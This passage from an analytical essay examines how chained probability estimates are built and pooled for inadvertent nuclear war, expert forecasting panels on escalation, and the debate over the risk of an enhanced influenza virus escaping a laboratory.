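Splitting the model into calm and crisis accounts for the most obvious dependence between events. In a crisis, officers need less evidence to alert their leaders, and the leaders are readier to believe that an attack is coming, so each branch has its own conditional probabilities. Barrett and colleagues otherwise assumed that the inputs were uncorrelated, except where one depends on another by construction.

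This implies that false alarms are no more frequent in a crisis than at other times. The National Academies relate an argument by Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, that gives a reason to doubt this. A government that fears a surprise attack may switch on extra, possibly less reliable warning systems, which would make it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to see a false one. If this doubled the number of alarms in crises, the half of the risk that comes from crises would roughly double, and the overall mean would rise from 2% to about 3% a year.

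Barrett and colleagues also assumed that terrorists do not time their attacks to crises, and conceded that this might be wrong. The error would probably matter less than it seems. If launches are limited to crises, ordinary alarms reach a missile attack conference at a median rate of 0.3% a year, and alarms from terrorism at 0.00008%. The terrorism rate is so low mainly because the two countries are in crisis only 0.16% of the time. If every attack happened during a crisis, or caused one, the rate would be about 600 times higher, or about 0.05% a year, still only a sixth of the rate from ordinary alarms.

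The independent draws for the leaders are harder to defend. A president who would ignore an alarm in a quiet month is probably also less likely than most to launch in a tense one, so drawing the two launch probabilities separately makes the model's range too narrow.

The model itself also makes the estimated chance of promotion depend on the alarm rate. Because n in the formula for promotion is the number of past alarms, a lower alarm rate means fewer alarms that officers are known to have stopped, and so a higher estimated chance of promotion. A rough calculation with average inputs shows that this effect almost cancels out a halving of the alarm rate. Threat assessment conferences average 1.71 a year for the two countries together, or about 63 in the 37 years that the model covers. The mean chance of promotion is then about 1 in 65, and the mean chance of launch is one third, so calm periods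 contribute 1.71 × 1/65 × 1/3, or 0.87% a year. If the alarm rate had been half as high, n would be about 32, the chance of promotion about 1 in 34, and the contribution 0.85% a year.

Halving the number of alarms hardly changes the answer, for the same reason that the number of initiating events made no difference to Hellman's. If there are r alarms a year, the estimated rate of promotion is r/(37r + 2) a year, which is just under 1/37 unless r is very small. The estimate for the calm branch therefore depends mostly on the fact that officers promoted no alarm in 37 years, and the seven years of alarm counts add little to it.

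Barrett and colleagues noticed that lowering the alarm rates reduced the risk less than proportionally, and gave this explanation. They varied the rate for the whole period since 1975, so their result shows how the risk estimate changes if past alarms were rarer than the American data suggest. It does not show the effect of installing better sensors, which would cut future alarms but leave the past record unchanged. In the rough calculation, halving only the future alarms halves the contribution from 0.87% to 0.44% a year.

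### Thirty-seven years without such a war

Barrett and colleagues checked their results against the absence of any inadvertent nuclear war between 1975 and 2012. If the probability were 8% a year, the chance of 37 years without such a war would be only about 5%, so an estimate above 8% would conflict with the record at the usual 95% level. Their mean estimate of 2% a year is consistent with the record.

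Almost any annual probability passes this test. The chance of 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war is 47% if the risk is 2% a year, and still about 7% if the risk is 7% a year, the top of the published range. The test also sets no lower limit, since a risk of one in a million a year fits the record better than any of the published figures. The authors expected many readers to find 8% too high to be a useful upper limit.

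The calm branch was also bound to pass, because the same quiet years had already been used to estimate it. The average rate of promotion cannot exceed one in 37 years, or 2.7% a year, and only a third of promotions lead to a launch, so the branch's mean launch rate is below 1% a year whatever the alarm rate.

Barrett and colleagues also compared their median of 0.9% a year with Hellman's estimate of about 1%. They pointed out that his estimate covers nuclear war from all causes, while theirs covers only false alarms. If both were right, false alarms would account for nearly all the risk, and the deliberate escalation that Hellman worried about would add almost nothing. The simulation also uses Hellman's crisis rate, so the two estimates are not independent.

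### Borrowing the range for another model

Analysts who want to use this estimate in their own models may have only the published figures. A common shortcut is to fit a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve, to the two ends of the 90% range. Its median is the square root of their product. For ends of 0.02% and 7%, that is 0.37% a year, less than half the simulation's median.

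Unlike the bell curve, the simulated distribution isn't symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Its median is 45 times its bottom end, but its top end is only about eight times its median. Fitting the curve to the two ends therefore lowers the median to their midpoint on that scale. The mean changes little, from 2% to 1.8%.

With launches limited to crises, the fit is worse. The median falls from 0.3% to 0.07%, while the mean rises from 1% to 2%. About two fifths of that mean comes from values above 100% a year, which are impossible for a probability. Going by the fitted means, ruling out launches in calm periods would make war slightly more likely. This result comes from the curve fitted to two published numbers, not from a changed assumption about missiles or leaders.

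The analyst could avoid this by choosing a curve that matches the median as well as the ends. Better still, she could use the original samples. According to the appendix by Barrett and colleagues, anyone can run the model in about a minute with a free version of its software.

### Whether to estimate the total at all

Five years later, two of the three researchers worked on a much broader model but did not estimate a probability. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) described 14 ways a nuclear war could begin, from deliberate first strikes to false alarms, and collected 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, the only actual nuclear war. They wrote that turning the model into probabilities would take considerable guesswork and would probably produce quite mistaken results.

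It is hard to know how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree. Baum and colleagues cite one study that found many close calls and another that found none since 1945. Excluding the Second World War, there were 59 incidents in about seven decades. The risk of nuclear war has been about 0.8% a year if each incident had a 1% chance of causing one, or about 0.008% if each had a 0.01% chance, and listing more incidents would not narrow that range.

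Baum and colleagues also suggest why a crisis and a false alarm are so dangerous together. In their picture, each state has an inclination to use nuclear weapons, which changes with events, and a threshold that this inclination must cross. A crisis may raise the inclination close to the threshold and a false alarm may push it over, although neither would have been enough alone. On this view, the size of the crisis matters as well as whether one occurs, so using only two branches, "calm" and "crisis", is a coarse approximation.

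In a 2023 report, the National Academies were also sceptical about estimates of total risk. They called the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear" because the uncertainties are so large and decision-makers differ in their attitudes to risk. Johns Hopkins APL traces the study behind the report to a proposal in Hellman's 2008 paper. The Academies listed seven classes of scenario that could lead to nuclear war and warned that leaving any out makes the total too low. The simulation mainly covers one of them, war through misinformation.

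The National Academies also caution against treating past false alarms as statistical data before checking that they still apply. Nobody outside the government can show that the American alarm counts do, and those counts were already thirty years old in 2013. The National Academies cite the 2013 model as an example of how a fault tree can support qualitative analysis, and do not mention its 0.9% figure there.

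The National Academies say in a 2024 follow-up that conditional probabilities capture the dependencies among events. However, conditional probabilities do not account for an error that the two launch probabilities share.

The case for such models is that analysts must state their assumptions to build them, and can use them to compare policies even when the estimate of total risk is unreliable. The National Academies conclude that relative risks may be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones. Barrett and colleagues compared two policies: keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast, and taking forces off high alert half the time without the other side being able to tell when. The table gives the median annual risk.

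| | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both lower their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

If crises are half as common as the model assumes, both 0.3% and 0.03% in the last column are double what they should be, but moving the submarines still cuts the risk tenfold because the uncertain rate of crises cancels out of the comparison. This does not help a government that has to weigh nuclear war against pandemics or other dangers, for which it needs the total risk. Baum and colleagues give that as one of the main reasons for wanting a total.

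Comparisons can also be wrong. The result for lowered alerts follows largely from an assumption. Barrett and colleagues assumed that a false alarm could not lead to a launch while alerts were lowered, so lowering alerts half the time roughly halves the risk. The result for submarines depends on the exponential formula for how long alarms last. With an average of 3.5 minutes, an extra 15 minutes resolves nearly all of them. If a few alarms take an hour to explain, the extra time helps much less. Barrett and colleagues say that they chose the exponential form for mathematical reasons and that it should be tested against data. NORAD would be the obvious source, but by their account it has released no information on its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

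## Panels of forecasters who estimate each step of nuclear escalation

Hellman based his probabilities for the late stages of his chain on remarks that officials had made about the Cuban missile crisis. A more systematic way to use opinion is to ask each member of a panel to estimate the probability of every stage, then pool the answers. The uncertainty range is then the spread of those answers, either from lowest to highest or between two percentiles.

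### Averaging before or after multiplying

Two forecasters might each estimate the probability of two steps, with one answering 0.5 for both and the other 0.1 for both. Averaging their answers for each step gives 0.3, and multiplying those averages gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the chain. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers first gives 0.25 and 0.01, which average to 0.13.

The results differ because the forecaster who gives a high probability for the first step also gives a high probability for the second. If each forecaster gave a high probability for one step and a low probability for the other, the difference would reverse.

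| Answers of the two forecasters | Average each stage, then multiply | Multiply each chain, then average |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.1) | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5) | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The range of the forecasters' own results also differs between the panels. The results are 0.01 and 0.25 in the first panel, and both are 0.05 in the second. A reader who saw only the range for each step, 0.1 to 0.5, could not tell the two panels apart.

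Whether to average the forecasters' estimates before or after multiplying the steps depends on why they disagree. If they hold different theories of how leaders behave, and either theory may be right, the probability of catastrophe is the average over the theories, 0.13. If they share a theory and their answers differ only by random error, averaging each step first removes some of that error. Disagreements about nuclear escalation seem to come more from different theories. The choice also matters more in longer chains. If one forecaster gives each of five steps a probability of 0.5 and another gives each 0.1, averaging each step first gives 0.2%, while averaging the products gives 1.6%.

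### The Carnegie workshops

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports on three one-day workshops that Jamie Kwong and colleagues held in 2024 on conflict between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Thirty-six people took part, including expert forecasters, nuclear policy experts, country specialists and a few psychologists. At each workshop, participants considered four invented crises set in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. In one, North Korea fires missiles at an air base in South Korea where the United States is preparing to store nuclear warheads.

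| Level | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The initial crisis |
| 1 | 100 more people have died |
| 2 | The adversary has put its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | The adversary has used a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States has used a nuclear weapon |
| 5 | The adversary has used a nuclear weapon against a US state |

Level 3 includes a test or demonstration, as long as it takes place outside the adversary's own territory. Level 5 stands for all-out war.

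Participants had to estimate the probability of moving from each level to the next, and could add probabilities for jumps, such as from an alert straight to an attack on a US state. The probability of all-out war is the sum of the probabilities of the sixteen routes from level 0 to level 5.

Kwong and colleagues multiplied each participant's stage probabilities to get that person's probability of war, then took the median across participants. They measured the spread as the ratio of the 85th percentile to the 15th. Multiplying before pooling keeps each person's answers together, so a participant who is pessimistic at every stage contributes one high estimate.

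The estimates spanned many orders of magnitude. In one China scenario, the probability of all-out war ranged from about 1 in 10²¹ to about 1 in 11, a factor of about 10²⁰. If the scenario had five equally likely steps, the lowest estimate would imply a probability of about 1 in 15,000 for each step, and the highest about 62%.

The published findings do not include how strongly participants' answers were correlated from one step to the next, although this could account for much of the spread. For example, the 15th and 85th percentiles might be 1% and 10% at each of five steps. If the same people give the low answers at every step, the 15th and 85th percentiles of the product differ by a factor of 100,000. If each person's answers are independent across steps and the answers follow a lognormal distribution, the factor is only about 170.

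Participants also disagreed about the route from the initial crisis to all-out war. Assuming an all-out war occurred, the average participant put a probability of 70% to 75% on a single route, although most had stressed in discussion how hard it was to foresee the course of a crisis. Yet for every scenario, the panel picked between five and eight different routes as the most likely. In one North Korean scenario, one participant was almost certain that an all-out war would come directly from the initial crisis, while another was certain that the crisis would pass through every level of escalation first.

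Participants could leave out jumps, which probably lowered some totals because a blank counted as zero. A participant who gives 1% to each of the five single steps gets a probability of 1 in 10 billion for all-out war. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of a direct jump to all-out war makes that total about 10,000 times higher. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that the design may have favoured step-by-step escalation, but says that asking for all fifteen probabilities in every scenario would have overloaded the participants.

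A less visible problem arose from facts that the scenarios left open, such as which party held the White House. The organisers told participants to average over them, weighting the probability under each party by that party's chance of being in power. This can create the pooling problem within a single participant's estimate. For example, a hawkish president might take each of two steps with probability 0.5, and a cautious one with probability 0.1. If the two are equally likely to be in office, the probability of both steps is 0.13, but a participant who uses equal weights at each step gets 0.09.

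To get 0.13, the participant has to notice that once the first step has happened, the president is five times as likely to be the hawk as not, which raises the probability of the second step from 0.3 to 0.43. Some participants struggled with conditional probabilities even after practice, so probably not many made this correction.

The Carnegie Endowment attributes the uncertainty to real disagreement about escalation, not to forecasting as a method. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists rejects such estimates altogether, arguing that a probability needs a large number of cases and that no conventional war has ever escalated to nuclear use through miscalculation. But officials do act on such probabilities. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, said in early 2025 that even a rise from 5% to 15% in the chance of Russian nuclear use was very serious, and that this concern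 was one reason the United States was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

### The risk of staying in London

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, asked whether people should leave major cities. Eight forecasters, five of them from the group, estimated in stages the probability that a nuclear explosion would kill a London resident within a month (Samotsvety 2022). J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist at the think tank New America who had worked on arms control for the US Senate, replied later that March with his own figures for the same stages.

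| Stage | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Scoblic's figure divided by Samotsvety's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| An informed resident cannot leave in time | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| A person still in London dies | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Death within the month | 24 in a million | 370 in a million | 15 |

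For someone with 50 years left to live, a 24-in-a-million risk of death is an expected loss of about ten hours of life. Samotsvety did not recommend leaving.

Samotsvety pooled its forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n forecasters, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. It gives very low answers much more influence than an ordinary average does. With all eight forecasters included, the pooled risk was 3.1 in a million, and individual answers ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 in a million. (The Carnegie Endowment quotes a slightly wider range, 0.00005 to 200.) Samotsvety removed the highest and lowest answers and reported 24 in a million, with a range of 7 to 61. Removing them raised the pooled estimate nearly eightfold and reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest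 answers from about a million to about nine.

Samotsvety did not specify whether it pooled forecasters' estimates for each stage or their final answers, but it probably pooled by stage, because the four pooled stage values multiply to 23.5 in a million, close to the published 24. If the group had pooled final answers, removing the highest and lowest would have raised the result from 3.1 to only about 10 in a million. With this pooling rule, the order of pooling and multiplying matters little by itself, but trimming by stage can remove different people at different stages. Samotsvety did not report whether forecasters who gave high estimates for one stage also gave high estimates for the next.

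The range of 7 to 61 also leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty. Eli Lifland, one of the eight, sketched a model with a range for every stage: 0.01% to 0.3% for the exchange, 10% to 50% for a hit on London, 10% to 60% for failing to escape and 30% to 100% for dying. If these are 90% ranges of independent lognormal distributions, the product has a 90% range of about 2 to 140 in a million, so his uncertainty alone spans a factor of about 75. Lifland made the model quickly and was not quite ready to endorse it.

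Scoblic's higher result comes mostly from his belief that leaders might well fail to control escalation once someone has used a nuclear weapon. Uncontrolled escalation would make a strike on London more likely, because many command centres and political leaders are there, and would leave residents less time to get out. He also expected crowded roads to slow them down. His figures for these two stages account for a factor of ten in the fifteenfold difference between his result and Samotsvety's. Because both figures depend on the same belief, their errors are related. Averaging the two forecasts stage by stage gives a risk of about 130 in a million, whereas averaging their final figures gives nearly 200 in a million.

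Two of the forecasters replied that their readers would leave before any nuclear exchange, and argued that this adjustment alone would bring Scoblic's estimate within the range of their sample. Using the published figures, the adjusted estimate is about 130 in a million, still slightly above the sample's highest individual answer. They also disputed his baseline, an annual probability of 0.38% for a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. This was the arithmetic mean of earlier forecasts, whereas the geometric mean of odds for the same forecasts was 0.13%. Scoblic accepted that this change would lower his estimate a little.

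Scoblic and the forecasters disagreed about how to express ignorance about escalation. Scoblic thought even odds were a reasonable starting point for whether London would be hit, because strategists are so divided. The forecasters replied that if there are four possible outcomes, such as containment in Ukraine or containment in Europe, total uncertainty would mean giving each a 25% chance. Scoblic objected that anyone could make a strike on London look unlikely by listing more kinds of containment. His objection is sound, but it also applies to even odds, which depend on listing only two outcomes.

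In October, Samotsvety (2022) put the probability of a nuclear strike on London at about 0.02% over the next one to three months, up from about 0.01% over the next month in its March forecast. It also gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. Russia did not, but this is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy, because a 16% chance of use already made non-use more likely.

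### Asking for the whole event

A panel can also estimate the probability of the final outcome directly, without estimating each stage. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. They surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

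| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Median as an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | about 0.25% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | about 0.05% |

Hellman's estimate of 1% a year comes to about 19% over the same period, so roughly three quarters of the experts were below it.

The middle half of the experts' answers spans a factor of about 18, far less than the spread in the Carnegie workshops. Part of the difference comes from the questions and how the spread was measured. A catastrophe from any cause over two decades is much harder to dismiss than all-out war growing out of one particular crisis, and the Carnegie measure covers the middle 70% of answers instead of the middle half. The method probably contributes too. Multiplying produces figures such as 1 in 10 billion, which few people would give if asked about war directly. Kwong and colleagues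 asked only for the probability of each step, so nobody can check whether their participants would have agreed with the products.

Williams and colleagues asked both the direct question and conditional ones, and found that people's answers were sometimes inconsistent. For example, some respondents gave a lower risk of catastrophe than in their direct answer both if an event happened and if it did not. The researchers dropped the inconsistent answers, which made up fewer than 5% of the total, but 50 of the 151 respondents had given at least one.

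Medians from separate questions can also be inconsistent with one another. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought that an invasion would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 2.3. Together, these figures imply that 58% of nuclear catastrophes would occur in futures with such an invasion. Yet the median expert gave conflict between China and the United States only a 10% to 15% chance of being the main cause of a catastrophe. Other dangers that coincide with an invasion might explain the difference, but the medians also come from partly different people, so together they may not describe any one expert's view.

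In *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Hu, Kamel and Story (2025) used forecasts from two workshops to build a Bayesian network, a model that links events by conditional probabilities. They put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030 at 1.3%. The estimate rises to 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and falls to 1.1% if it does not. They describe the 1.3% as consistent with earlier forecasts, but this agreement is weak support for the chain of estimates, because they started from an overall probability of nuclear use and worked backwards to its causes.

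Their network seems to link crises to nuclear use only through American deployments. If d is the probability of deployment, the published results match this formula to within rounding:

probability of an exchange = d × 3.4% + (1 − d) × 1.1%

If China takes control of Taiwan, d rises to 38% and the formula gives the published 2.0%. The formula caps the risk at 3.4%, however severe the crisis. Hu and colleagues modelled each crisis separately, so the network does not show what would happen if wars over Taiwan and in Korea broke out together.

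## Laboratory escape of an enhanced pathogen: from infection to pandemic to deaths

Laboratories report some of their accidents, which gives estimates of a pandemic that starts in a laboratory one advantage over estimates of nuclear war. In 2012, virologists published experiments in which they made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. The United States government paused funding for such work in October 2014. Two months later, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause with a chained estimate of the number of deaths expected from one year of such work.

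### From one infected worker to the number of deaths

The infection rate comes from reports to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories registered to handle dangerous pathogens reported four infections of workers at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels of containment. These laboratories operated for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate was about 0.2% per laboratory-year.

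Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a simulation by Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013), which they read as giving a 10% to 20% chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic. But they used a wider range from simpler models.

| Stage | Low value | High value | High divided by low | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker catches the virus, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1 | Four reported infections |
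| The infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% | 12 | Simple models |
| Share of the world infected | 24% | 38% | 1.6 | Past influenza pandemics |
| Share of the infected who die | 1% | 60% | 60 | A much weakened strain; known human cases of H5N1 bird flu |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.6 million | 800 | |

Like Hellman, Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the low values together and the high values together. The top two rows give a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. With a world population of 7 billion, the next two give 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths if a pandemic happens. Multiplying these results end to end gives 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths. (Without rounding along the way, the ends are about 1,700 and 1.9 million.)

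The original article put the deaths in a pandemic at between 2 million and 1.4 billion. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) corrected this range to 20 million to 1.6 billion. The error could be detected in the original, because the lower figure for expected deaths was 2,000 in both versions, but 0.01% of 2 million is only 200.

Most of the range's width comes from uncertainty about the share of infected people who die, and most of the rest from the chance of worldwide spread. If the three uncertain inputs are independent and uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale between their limits, a simulation gives a 90% range of about 6,000 to 560,000 expected deaths, which spans a factor of about 100 instead of 800. Expected deaths could fall outside both ranges, because Lipsitch and Inglesby say that the fatality rate could be below 1% and that the laboratories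 doing this work may be safer than average.

Lipsitch and Inglesby held the infection rate at a single value, 0.2% per laboratory-year, as Hellman did with his crisis rate. Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years give a 90% confidence interval of 0.07% to 0.45%. Including that uncertainty would widen the range of the final estimate to between 560 and 4.3 million deaths. Lipsitch and Inglesby regarded 0.2% as an underestimate because the four infections happened at biosafety level 3, while the 2,044 laboratory-years also include levels 2 and 4.

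Their other source suggests that the rate is even less certain. Level 3 laboratories at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. The CDC data show four infections in seven years among the roughly 10,000 people a year who had access to registered laboratories. That is 0.006% per person per year, about 1/165 of the other rate. Many people with access probably spend little time in the laboratory, but everyone with access would have to average only about 12 hours a year for that alone to explain the difference. Lipsitch and Inglesby reported one result per laboratory-year and the other per worker-year, so neither range reflects this disagreement.

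In *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015), a review of the competing estimates, Rozell complains about such inconsistent units. He also questions the use of expected deaths, because a 0.1% chance of 999 deaths and a 99.9% chance of one death have the same expected toll, though few people would treat them alike.

### Fouchier's one in a million

Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, heard Lipsitch present the estimate at a symposium in December 2014. He responded, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." A month later, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he put the infection rate in his laboratory at less than one in a million per laboratory-year, about 2,000 times lower than the 0.2%. The table splits that factor into its parts.

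| Adjustment | Divides the rate by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out infections with bacteria | 4 | No reported infection involved a virus, so he used "less than one" |
| Counting people instead of laboratories | 3.4 | 10 people have access in Rotterdam, against an average of 34 |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinating the staff | 2.9 | 65% efficacy in healthy adults |
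| Antiviral drugs after a possible exposure | 5 | 80% efficacy |
| All together | about 2,000 | |

Fouchier also lowered the estimated chance that an infection would spread. He divided the range of 5% to 60% by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by 100 again because the laboratory would quarantine anyone who might have been exposed, and by 2 because a virus adapted to ferrets should spread less well among people. He concluded that an infection from his laboratory would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

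Before rounding, the top of each side's range for pandemic risk is 12 times the bottom, because both sides used a range of 5% to 60% for one input and single values for the rest. Fouchier's range is 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, so each published range omits nearly all of the uncertainty the two sides were arguing about.

Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015) that some of Fouchier's adjustments are statistically unsound. Zero viral infections in 70,000 person-years do not show that the rate is below one per 70,000 person-years. If the rate were exactly that, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no infections. The usual 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of person-years, which triples Fouchier's figure. The 70,000 person-years also include people who worked only with bacteria,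 so the record for viruses is shorter by an unknown amount. Viral infections had occurred in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan.

They also accused Fouchier of counting the benefit of vaccines and drugs twice. Many workers in the CDC data already had such protection, so the 0.2% rate largely reflects infections that happened despite it. From clinical studies, they estimated that a vaccinated and treated worker would be 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

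Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, kept the CDC figure of 2 in 1,000 per laboratory-year. In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015) offered 2 in 10,000 as his "guestimate" for a laboratory with rigorous safety practices. He therefore assumed that good practice reduces the risk tenfold, as Fouchier had assumed for equipment and training, and neither had a measurement to support this. The other four adjustments account for the remaining gap of about 200-fold between their estimates.

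In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, Fouchier (2015) did not revise his estimate but conceded that his factor of ten needed more analysis. He also accepted that vaccines are not readily available for some of the strains and that safety measures cannot prevent someone from deliberately removing a virus.

### Safety measures that fail together

Multiplying the reductions from several safety measures is correct only if each measure works as well after the others have failed as it does in general. Suppose, for example, that a vaccine protects 65% of workers completely and does nothing for the other 35%. Every infected worker is then in the 35%, so the vaccine can't reduce how much virus they shed. Fouchier assumes that vaccination still reduces shedding in people it failed to protect from infection. It may, since real vaccines are rarely all or nothing,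 but a review cited by Lipsitch and Inglesby found no measurable effect on infectiousness.

Antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Suppose that 10 exposures in 100 go unnoticed, that every untreated exposure would cause an infection, and that drugs prevent 80% of the infections that the other 90 would cause. The unnoticed exposures then lead to 10 infections and the noticed ones to 18, so 36% of infected workers go home without anyone knowing they were exposed. Even if quarantine stops 99% of onward spread from the other infected workers, it reduces total spread by a factor of less than 3, not 100. Fouchier thought that electronic monitoring and inspection made an unnoticed exposure unlikely, but in the simulation by Merler and colleagues, 5% to 15% of escapes were never detected.

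Some accidents bypass every safety measure. In 2014 the CDC disclosed three incidents in which staff had moved dangerous material out of high containment because they believed it was harmless. A worker in another laboratory who opens such a sample may have no sealed cabinet, vaccine, drugs or quarantine. Fouchier's calculation does not include this route. He set the incidents aside because they had infected nobody, but they are still evidence about how often people bypass the barriers.

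If one infection in a hundred came from such an accident, neither of his two reductions by 100 would apply to it. With his other figures unchanged, the expected interval between pandemics from his laboratory would drop from 33 billion years to about 330 million. The risk would still be small, but it would be about 100 times larger, and nearly all of it would come from accidents that his chain leaves out.

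Human error is a likely source of these shared failures. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) notes that Fouchier mostly discussed mechanical systems. It argues that claims that good design will prevent a release are doubtful because human error causes a high proportion of incidents.

Lipsitch and Inglesby drew on work by the philosopher Toby Ord and colleagues to argue that when a calculation gives a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more than its result. For example, if there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's reasoning fails and the true infection rate is 0.2%, that possibility adds two in a million to his estimate of one in a million, tripling it.

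The later stages also depend on each other. If adaptation to ferrets weakens a virus in humans, it probably lowers both the virus's ability to spread and the share of patients it kills. In Lipsitch and Inglesby's example, a quarter of the strains are dangerous to people in both respects and the rest are not very harmful. The right correction is to multiply the expected deaths by 25% once. Applying the 25% separately to spread and to fatality would multiply them by one sixteenth, making the estimate four times too low.

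### From one laboratory to many

A government deciding whether to allow a type of research needs the risk from all the laboratories that do it. With a probability p of an escape per laboratory-year, the earlier formula for at least one event in several years becomes:

1 − (1 − p)^(number of laboratories × number of years)

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, applied this to ten laboratories over ten years. The CDC rate of 0.2% a year gives 18%. For a worst case they used 2.4% a year, from a risk assessment for an animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, and got 91%. They multiplied the 91% by 30%, their highest value for the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic, and reported a worst case of 27%.

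Their own inputs give a higher worst case. At 2.4% a year, a hundred laboratory-years would produce 2.4 escapes on average, and each could start a pandemic, but multiplying 91% by 30% counts only one. Multiplying the annual escape rate by 30% first gives a 0.72% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, and applying the formula to that gives the correct figure of 51% over the decade. At the CDC rate, more than one escape is unlikely, so the correction only raises the result from 5.4% to 5.8%.

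The Kansas figure also fits the next stage poorly, because it concerns the release of foot-and-mouth virus, which threatens livestock, while the 30% is the chance of a pandemic after a laboratory worker has caught a virus that spreads between people. Klotz and Sylvester's lowest estimate of the chance that one infected worker leads to a pandemic was 1%. Combined with the CDC rate, that makes the risk over the decade 0.2%. Rozell leaves out this value, giving their range as 5% to 27%.

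The formula assumes that laboratories fail independently, but they may share training manuals, equipment suppliers or mistaken beliefs about a virus. In the extreme case, one faulty procedure causes an escape from all ten laboratories in the same year or from none. Each laboratory still has a 0.2% chance of an escape each year, but the probability of at least one escape in ten years drops from 18% to 2%. Any such failure would infect ten workers, though, and if each infection has a 30% chance of starting a pandemic, a pandemic is then 97% likely. The risk of a pandemic over the decade is therefore 1.9%, compared with 5.8% for independent laboratories.

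Shared causes of failure therefore lower this estimate and raise Fouchier's. In his chain, a pandemic requires every barrier to fail, which is more likely when barriers tend to fail together. This estimate covers many laboratories, where one failure is enough, and when failures cluster in the same year, more years have none.

In his 2015 letter, Klotz considered 30 laboratories over ten years. The probability that at least one infected worker across them would carry the virus into the community in that time depends almost entirely on which estimate of the rate is correct.

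| Rate per laboratory-year | Source of the rate | At least one escape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | CDC reports | 45% |
| 2 in 10,000 | Klotz's guess for a very safe laboratory | 5.8% |
| 1 in a million | Fouchier | 0.03% |

Klotz argued that even Fouchier's rate was unacceptable. He combined it with a 10% chance that an infection would cause a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it did, to get 14 expected deaths a year for each laboratory. His calculation accounts for Fouchier's safety measures in the chance of infection but not in the chance of spread. Replacing the 10% with Fouchier's figure of about one in 100,000 would give 0.0014 expected deaths a year. Fouchier also objected that "just over a handful" of laboratories had done this work, all with rigorous safety practices. Cutting the number of laboratories from 30 to 6 would lower the 45% to 11%, a small change compared with the disagreement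 over the rate.

### The animal-disease laboratory in Kansas

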